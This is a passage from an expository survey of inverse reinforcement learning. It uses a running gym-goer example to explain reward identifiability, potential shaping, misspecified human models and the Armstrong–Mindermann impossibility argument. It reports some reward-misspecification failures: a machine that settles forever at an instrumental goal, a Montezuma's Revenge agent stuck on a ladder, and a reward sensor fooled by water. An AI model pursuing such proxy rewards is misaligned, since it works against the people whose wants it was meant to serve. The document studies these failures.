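| As before | 73% | 73% |
| The gym is full half the time | 73% | 62% |
| The gym has closed for good | 73% | 50% |
| She becomes less patient (γ = 0.5) | 73% | 64% |
| She pays a fee, worth 0.5 to her, before leaving home | 62% | 62% |

The third row shows that an assistant using the first reward would keep sending her to a gym that no longer exists, even though that reward fitted her past behaviour perfectly.

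This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are, because in their version the reward for a step also depends on where the step leads. After shaping, setting out for the gym and arriving there has a reward of 0, but setting out and ending up at the bakery still has a reward of 1, which exactly makes up for the missed workout. A designer who knows the original reward can include the reward for ending up at the bakery, but an observer who has only ever seen her arrive at the gym has no evidence about it. The predictions in the second column use a reward of 0 for setting out, wherever it leads.

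The last row of the table shows a prediction that holds despite the ambiguity. Adding a known amount to the rewards, without changing the transitions, doesn't change the difference between any two candidates, so they still predict the same behaviour. Predictions about route choice are usually safe too. If travellers don't discount the later parts of a trip, shaping adds the same amount to every route between two places, so the ranking of the routes stays the same even if a road closes. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that whole classes of such predictions are robust, although others depend heavily on what the researcher assumes.

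### Assuming more about the reward

Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, often setting it to zero. For this "anchor" action, the formula for r becomes an equation with only V unknown. Its single solution gives V, which then determines all the other rewards. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model.

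Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because a model with an anchor can still fit any behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong predictions in a new environment. The gym example supports them. A natural choice is to set the rewards for going to the bakery and for the trips home to zero. This forces x = 1 and y = 0, which rules out any enjoyment of the workout before the observer looks at the data. Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who pay to read serial fiction one episode at a time. The anchor there is giving up on the series, since a reader who gives up gets nothing more from it.

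Machine learning researchers more often assume that rewards depend only on the state. Setting out for the gym and setting out for the bakery both happen at home, so they must have the same reward, which means x = 0 and y = 1.11. The usual assumptions of the two fields therefore lead to opposite conclusions about what she enjoys, and both fit her behaviour perfectly.

Justin Fu's adversarial method, which the last section described, relies on the state-only assumption. Kang shows that the training itself recovers only log π, which the observer could have got by counting actions. Getting the reward from log π depends on the assumption, which determines the reward, up to a constant, only if every non-constant Φ would make the shaping term differ between actions in some state. The gym example doesn't meet this condition. She is home on every other step whatever she chooses, so her choices can't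 show whether she would rather be at home or out. Giving her the option of staying in would fix this.

Another approach is to prefer the simplest reward that fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider people whose rewards may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because it arises again at every step. They look for the reward function that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each reward over as many steps as it can explain before starting another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. But tastes may drift gradually, in which case a reward with few changes is wrong. Simplicity also can't settle the gym example, because both of the main candidates have a single nonzero reward. Ng and Russell's penalty on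 the size of rewards would pick setting out, but only because its reward is 1 and the other candidate's is 1.11, a difference that comes from discounting.

### Watching in more than one environment

The table also suggests a way to find out what she enjoys without assuming the answer. If the gym starts turning people away half the time, the gap in Q becomes x + 0.45y. Estimating this gap from her new choices gives a second equation alongside x + 0.9y = 1, so we can solve for x and y. If she still sets out for the gym on 73% of days, she enjoys setting out, and if this falls to 62%, she enjoys the workout.

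In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied a version of this problem in which the observer chooses a series of environments for the person to act in. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition in terms of shaping. The observer cannot identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, where the two are not both trivial, can produce the same wrong reward.

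This is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place I − γT_a and I − γ′T′_a side by side, where T_a and T′_a are the action's matrices of transition probabilities in the first and second environments. They then stack the results for all the actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of its independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions passed the test.

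Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes something the person can't influence, such as the weather, observing her in any number of environments won't identify her reward. She may enjoy sunny days more than rainy ones, but if this is equally true at the gym and at the bakery, it never affects what she does. Their more modest aim is to predict her behaviour in a new environment. This is possible whenever observing her there wouldn't rule out any more candidate rewards, because the remaining candidates then all imply the same behaviour. They tested this on a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. Observing the firm at two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, did not identify its reward, but it was enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales,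 remaining capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly.

These tests used exact policies, but small differences between environments help little with real data. If the gym were full on only one day in 100, the two explanations' predictions of the gym-goer's behaviour would differ by about a fifth of a percentage point, a gap that would take centuries of daily outings to detect. The method also assumes that her rewards stay the same when her circumstances change. If a crowded gym is less pleasant, the change meant to reveal her rewards also alters them. Comparing two people with different discount factors requires an even stronger assumption, that both have the same rewards.

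Observing a person in one environment can sometimes reveal as much as observing her in several, if she knows that it will end. With one step left, she would have time to set out for the gym but not to arrive, so only x would matter. She would choose the gym 73% of the time if she enjoys setting out and 50% if she enjoys the workout. Cao and colleagues prove that a known end can identify the whole reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time and the available actions vary enough in where they lead.

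When the person is responding to someone else, an observer may be able to create the variation. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) gives the example of rangers who want to work out what poachers are after. If the rangers always patrol in the same way, the poachers' behaviour reveals only how attractive each option is against that patrol, averaged over where the rangers might be. The researchers prove that in some games even unlimited data of this kind leaves the rangers with a bad strategy. They propose choosing patrols partly for what the poachers' response would reveal. The loss from acting on the estimate then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, and no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the poachers respond to each patrol as it comes, but poachers who realised they were being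 tested might deliberately mislead the rangers.

Behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines a person's reward function except for a constant added to every reward. Cao and colleagues note that finding that constant would require directly observing the person's rewards, or her value function, in at least one state. A later section considers whether dopamine recordings could provide such observations.

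### Keeping every reward that fits

Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues have proposed reporting all the rewards that fit the behaviour, which they call the feasible set, instead of choosing one. For the gym-goer, this is the set of rewards for which x + 0.9y = 1. Reporting the whole set avoids claiming more than the behaviour shows, but a machine that has to act in a new environment still needs a way to choose between rewards that lead to different actions.

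In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort existing methods into three groups. Most use any reward from the set that fits the behaviour as if it were the right one. Others choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the set. This can be very cautious and hard to compute, and it requires a limit on the size of rewards, since otherwise the worst case is infinitely bad. A third group, which includes Bayesian IRL, averages over the set. But the average depends on how much weight each reward gets, and the obvious choice, equal weight for all rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others before any behaviour is observed.

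Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the value function and the gaps in Q instead of the rewards. Every policy is then compatible with an equally large set of rewards. They also found a simple formula for the average of each set, the reward centroid. For a maximum-entropy person, the centroid follows from the formula in the identification theorem. Each feasible reward is log π(a | s) plus terms that depend on v, and v is equally likely to be positive or negative, so those terms average to zero. The centroid is therefore log π(a | s), the reward that Rawat and Rust use as their warning.

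The centroid therefore favours whatever the person did most often. In one simulation, an expert moved a few squares to the right on a grid and stopped. Lazzati and Metelli then reversed the controls, so that "right" moved left, and had a program use the centroid to plan its moves. In the squares the expert had visited, the program tried to repeat the expert's actions, much like another program they had built to imitate the expert. For the gym-goer, the centroid puts all the reward on setting out, so an assistant that used it would send her to the closed gym every day.

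## Allowing for human error and false belief

So far the observer has known how the gym-goer turns her rewards into behaviour. Researchers call this mapping, including its biases and limits, her planner. If the observer assumes the wrong planner, the observer's method is misspecified. Suppose she enjoys the workout, with its reward of 1.11, but is less patient than the observer thinks, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. She would go to the gym on 64% of days, and an observer who correctly assumed that only the workout matters would estimate its reward at 0.62, little more than half the true value. Watching her for longer would make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

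Boltzmann rationality allows only for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. If someone smokes every day and wishes they could stop, a method that can explain behaviour only by noise or preference will infer that they want to smoke, because random mistakes would be unlikely to recur so consistently.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences together with two kinds of systematic error, false belief and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1 per day, someone offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the comparison is 3.23 against 3.44, so they prefer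 to wait for the $110, but after those 30 days they switch to the $100. This reversal never happens with an ordinary discount factor, because a day's delay always shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

Evans and colleagues' main example is a walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her and the café 30, the shop is three steps from her start and the café six, and k = 1. At the start, the café is worth 30/7 ≈ 4.3 and the doughnut 10/4 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth the full 10 and the café, three steps further on, only 7.5. They call Alice naive because she does not foresee this change in her preference. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, meaning that she correctly predicts her own future choices,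 so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route is nine steps, the café is still worth 3 to her at the start, more than the doughnut's 2.5.

The inference works as in Bayesian IRL, except that each candidate now describes a whole person, including their utilities, beliefs, value of k, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). Alice's walk is inefficient whichever place she prefers, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. So either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. Beth's choice might be explained by a false belief. If a noodle shop on her route is closed and she may not have known, perhaps she was going there for noodles and settled for the café.

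Nobody knows the true preferences of an imaginary walker, so Evans and colleagues compared their method's inferences with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated four explanations of a walk like Alice's or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the walker had given in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker believed, and the method's three most probable kinds of explanation were also the three most common. The third most directly tested whether a preference could be inferred that went against the raw count of choices. Fifty people saw two walks ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the café. The method gave this a probability of 59%, whereas a version without hyperbolic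 discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. But 54% of 50 people is too close to half to show that people allow for temptation when they infer preferences, and agreement with human judges is weak evidence of accuracy because the judges may be wrong.

### Learning the biases from data

This approach works only for biases that somebody has thought to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who attributed his behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this might delete the draft so that he could write it again.

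They tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs behaviour. This is impossible without further assumptions, as the next section explains, so they tried two different ones. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards for another 1,000. In the other, no rewards were known, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The simulated demonstrators walked around grids of 14 by 14 squares with various biases, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it planned with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

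| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimality | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 71 | 82 | 87 | 98 |
| Optimal with noise | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Naive with noise | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
| Average of all twelve | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

The exact planner in the last column assumes a near-optimal demonstrator and plans by direct calculation instead of with a network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. This is true for demonstrators without noise, because they nearly always end up at the best square, biased or not, and an exact planner that ignores their biases can still work out where that square is. With noise, the exact planner usually did much worse, and the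 learned planners had the best averages overall. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal behaviour, the method that was not told any of the rewards collected almost no reward, so it depended heavily on the assumption that people are roughly competent.

### When irrational behaviour says more

An observer can learn more about what a person wants when the person has known biases than when the person is perfectly rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and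 otherwise merged normally. Seeing which of these happened halved the observer's uncertainty, provided the observer knew how far ahead the driver planned.

The gym-goer's bakery days are informative for the same reason. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies it completely. They also simulated eight kinds of bias in small random environments. Every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour at some strength. Uncertainty in the situation can also help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions on incomplete evidence and have to trade one kind of mistake against another. A doctor's decisions to treat obvious disease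 don't show how she weighs a missed case against a needless treatment, but her borderline decisions do. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the person decides suboptimally.

The benefit can disappear if the observer gets the bias wrong. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as noisy, it often ended up with worse beliefs about their rewards than it had before seeing any behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted walker went to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for her to consider, and the observer inferred that the nearby one must be almost as good. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to prevent this. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than those who assumed noise, and so did observers who assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness.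 All the people in these experiments were simulated, because the inferences couldn't be checked against real people's true rewards, which are unknown.

### How wrong the planner can be

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the planner leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse writes that IRL may be feasible if the two errors are proportional, and that otherwise "we should probably give up on IRL".

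Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality can still identify the best action in each state, provided the person takes that action more often than any other. This is because the observer will fit a reward that makes more frequent actions better, whatever the person's policy. So the observer can have the wrong β, or the gym-goer's mistakes can follow some other pattern, as long as she gets it right more often than not. But the *sizes* of the rewards may be wrong, which can matter once circumstances change. The result also does not cover someone like Alice, who gives in to temptation almost every time she passes the shop.

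Errors about discounting are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard methods are not safe against a wrong discount factor, and in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they show that even a tiny error in it can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The cause is potential shaping, whose additions can be huge and cancel only at the right discount factor. Suppose that the gym-goer hates the trip to the gym (x = −99) and loves the workout (y = 111.11). Then x + 0.9y = 1, and she goes on 73% of days as before. An observer who knows how she feels about the trip, but thinks her discount factor is 0.91, solves −99 + 0.91y = 1 and gets y = 109.89. At her real discount factor, this estimate gives the gym an advantage of

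−99 + 0.9 × 109.89 ≈ −0.10,

so the fitted reward ranks the bakery first. An error of 0.01 has reversed her preference. Small errors about the transition probabilities can do the same. Few people feel this strongly about a trip to the gym, but large costs now for large benefits later are common in decisions about education, savings or medical treatment, which are also decisions where an assistant's advice would matter.

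In the same month as Skalse and Abate's first paper, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the planner by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They first show that if actions can vary continuously, as when steering a car, then for any record of behaviour there is a planner almost identical to the assumed one for which the inferred reward is very wrong. But this planner is very contrived, because under some rewards the person must be far more likely than assumed to take exactly the recorded actions, but no more likely to take almost identical ones.

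To rule out such cases, they assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters θ, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. They then prove that

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)],

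where θ̂ is the estimate. If the person's only bias is a wrong discount factor, the KL divergence is at most

2kR |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)),

where k is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ̂ is the assumed discount factor.

The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards and assume that the data single out one reward function, while Skalse and Abate's examples rely on rewards that shaping has made very large. Even with this limit, the guarantee is weak. For the gym-goer, with two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound on the KL divergence is 4.4, whereas the divergence between her actual behaviour and tossing a coin every morning is only 0.11. The theorem therefore shows that the error goes to zero as the model improves, but gives little indication of how good a model has to be.

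Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game of steering a spacecraft down to a landing pad, and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the observer a series of planners ranging from near-optimal play to this imitation. The observer's error fell smoothly as the planner got closer to the imitation. But the unknown reward was a single number, and the behaviour treated as true was the pooled imitation of all ten players, so the experiment falls short of inferring what one person cares about.

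Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid choosing a planner by recording the behaviour of several imperfect people and assuming only a limit on how far each falls short of the best possible return. Each person's behaviour then rules out the rewards under which that person would have done worse than the limit allows. Suppose Ann splits her evenings equally between the gym and the bakery, Bob splits his equally between the gym and the cinema, and both want the same thing and get at least half of what they could. Then they can't want only the bakery, because Bob would be getting nothing. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can identify which rewards make the best policy optimal, even if none of them is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and a method based on ranking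 the demonstrators stay wrong by a fixed amount. The method's weakness is that someone has to set the limits without knowing the true reward, and a limit that is too strict rules that reward out.

### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that a person's planner stays the same, but people often find out what they like by trying things. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who samples many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They ask what an observer can infer from watching this process without seeing the rewards, and the answer depends on how the person learns.

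A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss, compared with having made the best choice from the start, shrinks to zero. This guarantees that she finds the best option, and an observer can do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is best. Some no-regret learners reveal more, but no method can be sure of recovering the rest of a learner's reward function from the absence of regret alone. A woman who goes to the gym every day from the first day has no regret whether the gym is far better than the bakery or only equally good. Because she behaves the same way in both cases, any estimate of her reward function will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long she continues.

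The other kind of learner acts according to the Boltzmann formula on her current estimate of the rewards, and this estimate converges to the truth. She keeps choosing the worse option at a rate that depends on how much worse it is. The observer can therefore count her choices, take logarithms and divide by β to find how far apart the rewards are. Suppose the gym-goer starts out knowing nothing about either place, goes to each on half of the first 100 days, and then settles at 73% for the gym. Counting from the first day, the observer would estimate the gap between the rewards at 0.47 after 200 days, 0.88 after 1,000 and 0.98 after 10,000. The early days bias the estimate, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so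 the average error per day still approaches zero. The guarantee weakens if she rarely chooses some option, and the observer needs to know β.

This recovers the rewards only if each choice has no effect on later ones. Otherwise, the learner chooses according to Q, so the same calculation recovers the differences in Q between actions.

### Means taken for ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the results can be very bad if a machine gives even a little reward to something that is only a means.

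Their example has three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* has −1 and the *terminal goal* has M, a large number. From the common state, trying to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the instrumental goal the machine can stay or move to the terminal goal, which always leads back to the common state. What counts is the average reward per step. Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The best policy is always to move, which spends 1/1.02 of the time in the common state and 0.01/1.02 in each of the others, for an average of

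(0.01 × 20 − 0.01 × 1)/1.02 ≈ 0.19.

Now suppose the machine's reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal +1, a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. Under this function, always moving gives an average of 0.21, while staying at the instrumental goal gives 1. The machine therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there forever, and the person gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result. This happens whenever ε is below 1/19. If returning to the terminal goal were easier than that, the machine would do better to keep moving.

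Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it does not cause this problem because it rewards the change in potential from one step to the next. A machine that stays where it is gets nothing extra, whereas here the machine gets the extra reward again at every step.

Such errors are likely because people judge things partly by what they expect to follow. One common way of learning rewards (covered in a later section) is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider how good the final situation is, and each clip shows a single step, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward. In the example, with the common state at 0, it would assign a reward of about 18.6 to the instrumental goal and 19.8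 to the terminal goal, although the person dislikes being at the instrumental goal. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. A 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues found something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. A program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

An earlier paper, Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposes a way to keep means and ends apart. They assume that a person scores each clip by its bootstrapped return,

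r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

the rewards in the clip plus V, the person's own estimate of how good the future looks from where the clip ends. V may be wrong. Imagine a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and mistakenly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. She will prefer a clip in which it heads for the left edge. An observer who assumed that she knew the layout might infer that she wants the robot at the left edge. An observer who fits r and V separately can put her choice down to a high V there, and leave the reward with the treasure.

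We can separate r from V because clips that end in the same place have the same V, so a choice between them depends only on r. Choices between clips with different endings then provide information about V. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a person's preferences between clips match her preferences between the futures she imagines following them, any r that fits her preferences between clips also represents her preferences between whole futures, even if what she imagines is unrealistic. The method also works for people who only add up the rewards in the clip, since their V is zero everywhere.

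They tested the method on two simulated people with the same goal, one of whom believed that the robot could walk through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, on a grid of only 25 squares. It needed fewer comparisons when all the clips ended in the same place. Both simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed, apart from random noise, and each had one fixed V. Real people may differ in both respects. For example, Alice's view of the street outside the doughnut shop changes between setting out and arriving there, and no single V can represent both views.

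## Whether wants can be separated from mistakes by observation alone

All the methods in the last section needed information or assumptions beyond a record of what people did. Evans and colleagues, for example, listed the possible biases in advance, and Shah and colleagues either supplied some of the rewards or started from the assumption that people plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that every method needs such additions. They imagine an observer who always prefers the simplest explanation and knows what a person would do in every situation, and conclude that even this observer could not distinguish what the person wants from the mistakes she makes.

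Separating wants from mistakes is much easier when the observer already knows one of them. Tennis players, like chess players, want to win, and Rawat and Rust note that knowing the reward makes it easier to work out what a player believes about her chances. Outside games, an observer rarely knows what people want or what mistakes they make.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

A person's planner p turns her reward function R into a policy π, so π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π and the environment perfectly and must infer p and R. They call a pair (p, R) compatible if p(R) = π.

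Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It also rules out few planners, since a planner is compatible with π if it would produce π for at least one reward function.

In Bayesian IRL, the observer needs the probability of the behaviour under each candidate reward, which is

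P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. The left side has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Ramachandran and Amir put all of it on Boltzmann rationality. This is a demanding assumption, because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, someone who followed the Boltzmann formula perfectly would have to know the value of every action perfectly.

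The rest of the argument uses three compatible pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. They are easiest to understand if nothing is random, so the example here is one particular stretch of 100 days, 73 at the gym and 27 at the bakery, with the date included in the state.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine with this reward would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what she did, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
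| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she did that day, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing exactly the same |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she did that day, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing it |

Nobody would believe any of these about the gym-goer, but people do make assumptions close to the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the resulting purchases that people like the product.

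The trick behind the anti-greedy pair works on every compatible pair. The negation of a planner p is the planner −p that treats each reward as if its sign were reversed, that is, (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so if (p, R) is compatible, (−p, −R) is also compatible and has the opposite reward.

Take the gym-goer as earlier sections described her, Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and a reward of 1 for setting out for the gym. Her mirror image has a reward of −1 for setting out for the gym, and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(−Q), so she tends to pick what she likes less. Her Q-values are the original ones with the sign changed, about −4.11 for the gym and −3.11 for the bakery. The probability that she goes to the gym is therefore

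exp(4.11) / (exp(4.11) + exp(3.11)) ≈ 0.73.

She hates the gym and goes on 73 days in 100. Watching her in several environments can resolve potential shaping, but it doesn't help here. If the gym closes or starts to charge a fee, the two women still behave identically, provided that the reversal is complete. (The one who hates the gym must also enjoy parting with her money.)

### What a wrong guess can cost

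A machine that can't tell the two women apart might look for a policy that does tolerably well by both. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a limit on this approach for a related problem, in which a robot's reward sensor may be faulty. Suppose the robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower. Without further information, it cannot determine whether showers are highly rewarding or water has short-circuited the sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people, treating behaviour as a distorted signal of what a person wants.

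To prove it, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the machine act for T steps. Each reward function R has a reverse, 1 − R. Whatever the machine does, its totals under the two add up to T, so if it collects G under R, it collects T − G under the reverse. Let M be the highest total that any policy could collect under R, and m the lowest. The highest total under the reverse is then T − m. The machine's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy, is

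M − G under R, and

(T − m) − (T − G) = G − m under the reverse.

These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. For the R that makes M − m largest, M − m is the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward, so the machine risks at least half of that maximum.

Suppose a machine decides whether the gym-goer goes to the gym or the bakery on each of 100 days. She gets a reward of 1 either for each gym day or for each bakery day, but the machine doesn't know which. If it always sends her to the gym, its regret (the reward she misses) is 0 or 100. If it alternates, its regret is 50 in both cases, and no policy guarantees less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, only one of which has any reward. A machine that doesn't know which one can do no better than alternate, which loses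 half of the attainable value.

This bound concerns the worst case, so it counts the possibility that the woman hates everything she does equally with the ordinary explanation of her behaviour. Leaving the gym-goer alone gives a regret of 27 or 73, and the possibility of 73 makes this worse than tossing a coin for her every morning. Few people would choose the coin, because the ordinary explanation is far more probable, but nothing in her behaviour supports that judgement. The bound also requires that every reward and its reverse remain possible, so it no longer applies once the observer is entitled to assume something about the planner.

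### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The degenerate pairs are among the simplest by this measure, so Occam's razor does not eliminate them.

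First, anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward. This takes only a short extra instruction, of length a, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

Second, anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with another short instruction, of length b, such as "return π whatever the reward" or "give 1 for whatever π would do". Hence

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

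for every compatible pair (p, R), including the right one. The mirror image of the right pair is about as simple as the right pair itself, because getting from one to the other takes only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that all this depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right account of the gym-goer is a single character and every other account is extremely long. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They count a language as reasonable if it can express the operations in the proof briefly, as ordinary languages can. Finding the action with the highest reward, for instance, takes little more than a loop. A language that made the right pair short and its mirror image long would need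 the difference between wanting and dreading built in, which would itself be an assumption about people.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. The indifferent planner is as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it has to compute what she would do again for each action it compares, but a planner with access to the reward's source code can avoid this repetition. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the others.

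So far, the degenerate pairs have been shown to be about as simple as the simplest possible pair. To show that Occam's razor would favour them over the right pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the right pair to be clearly more complex than the policy, which they only conjecture. Their main reason is that the right pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. For example, in a study by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to separate the error in each bid from the person's liking for chocolate, a detail the degenerate pairs omit.

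This argument has a gap. The right pair is complex, but so is the policy, which includes every quirk of the person's behaviour. If the shortest program for her behaviour already keeps her wants and her errors in separate parts, the right pair may be the simplest of all, and the degenerate pairs are the same program with extra code around it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour for thousands of years without finding one. This is weak evidence, since nobody has had a person's complete policy or been able to search through all the short programs.

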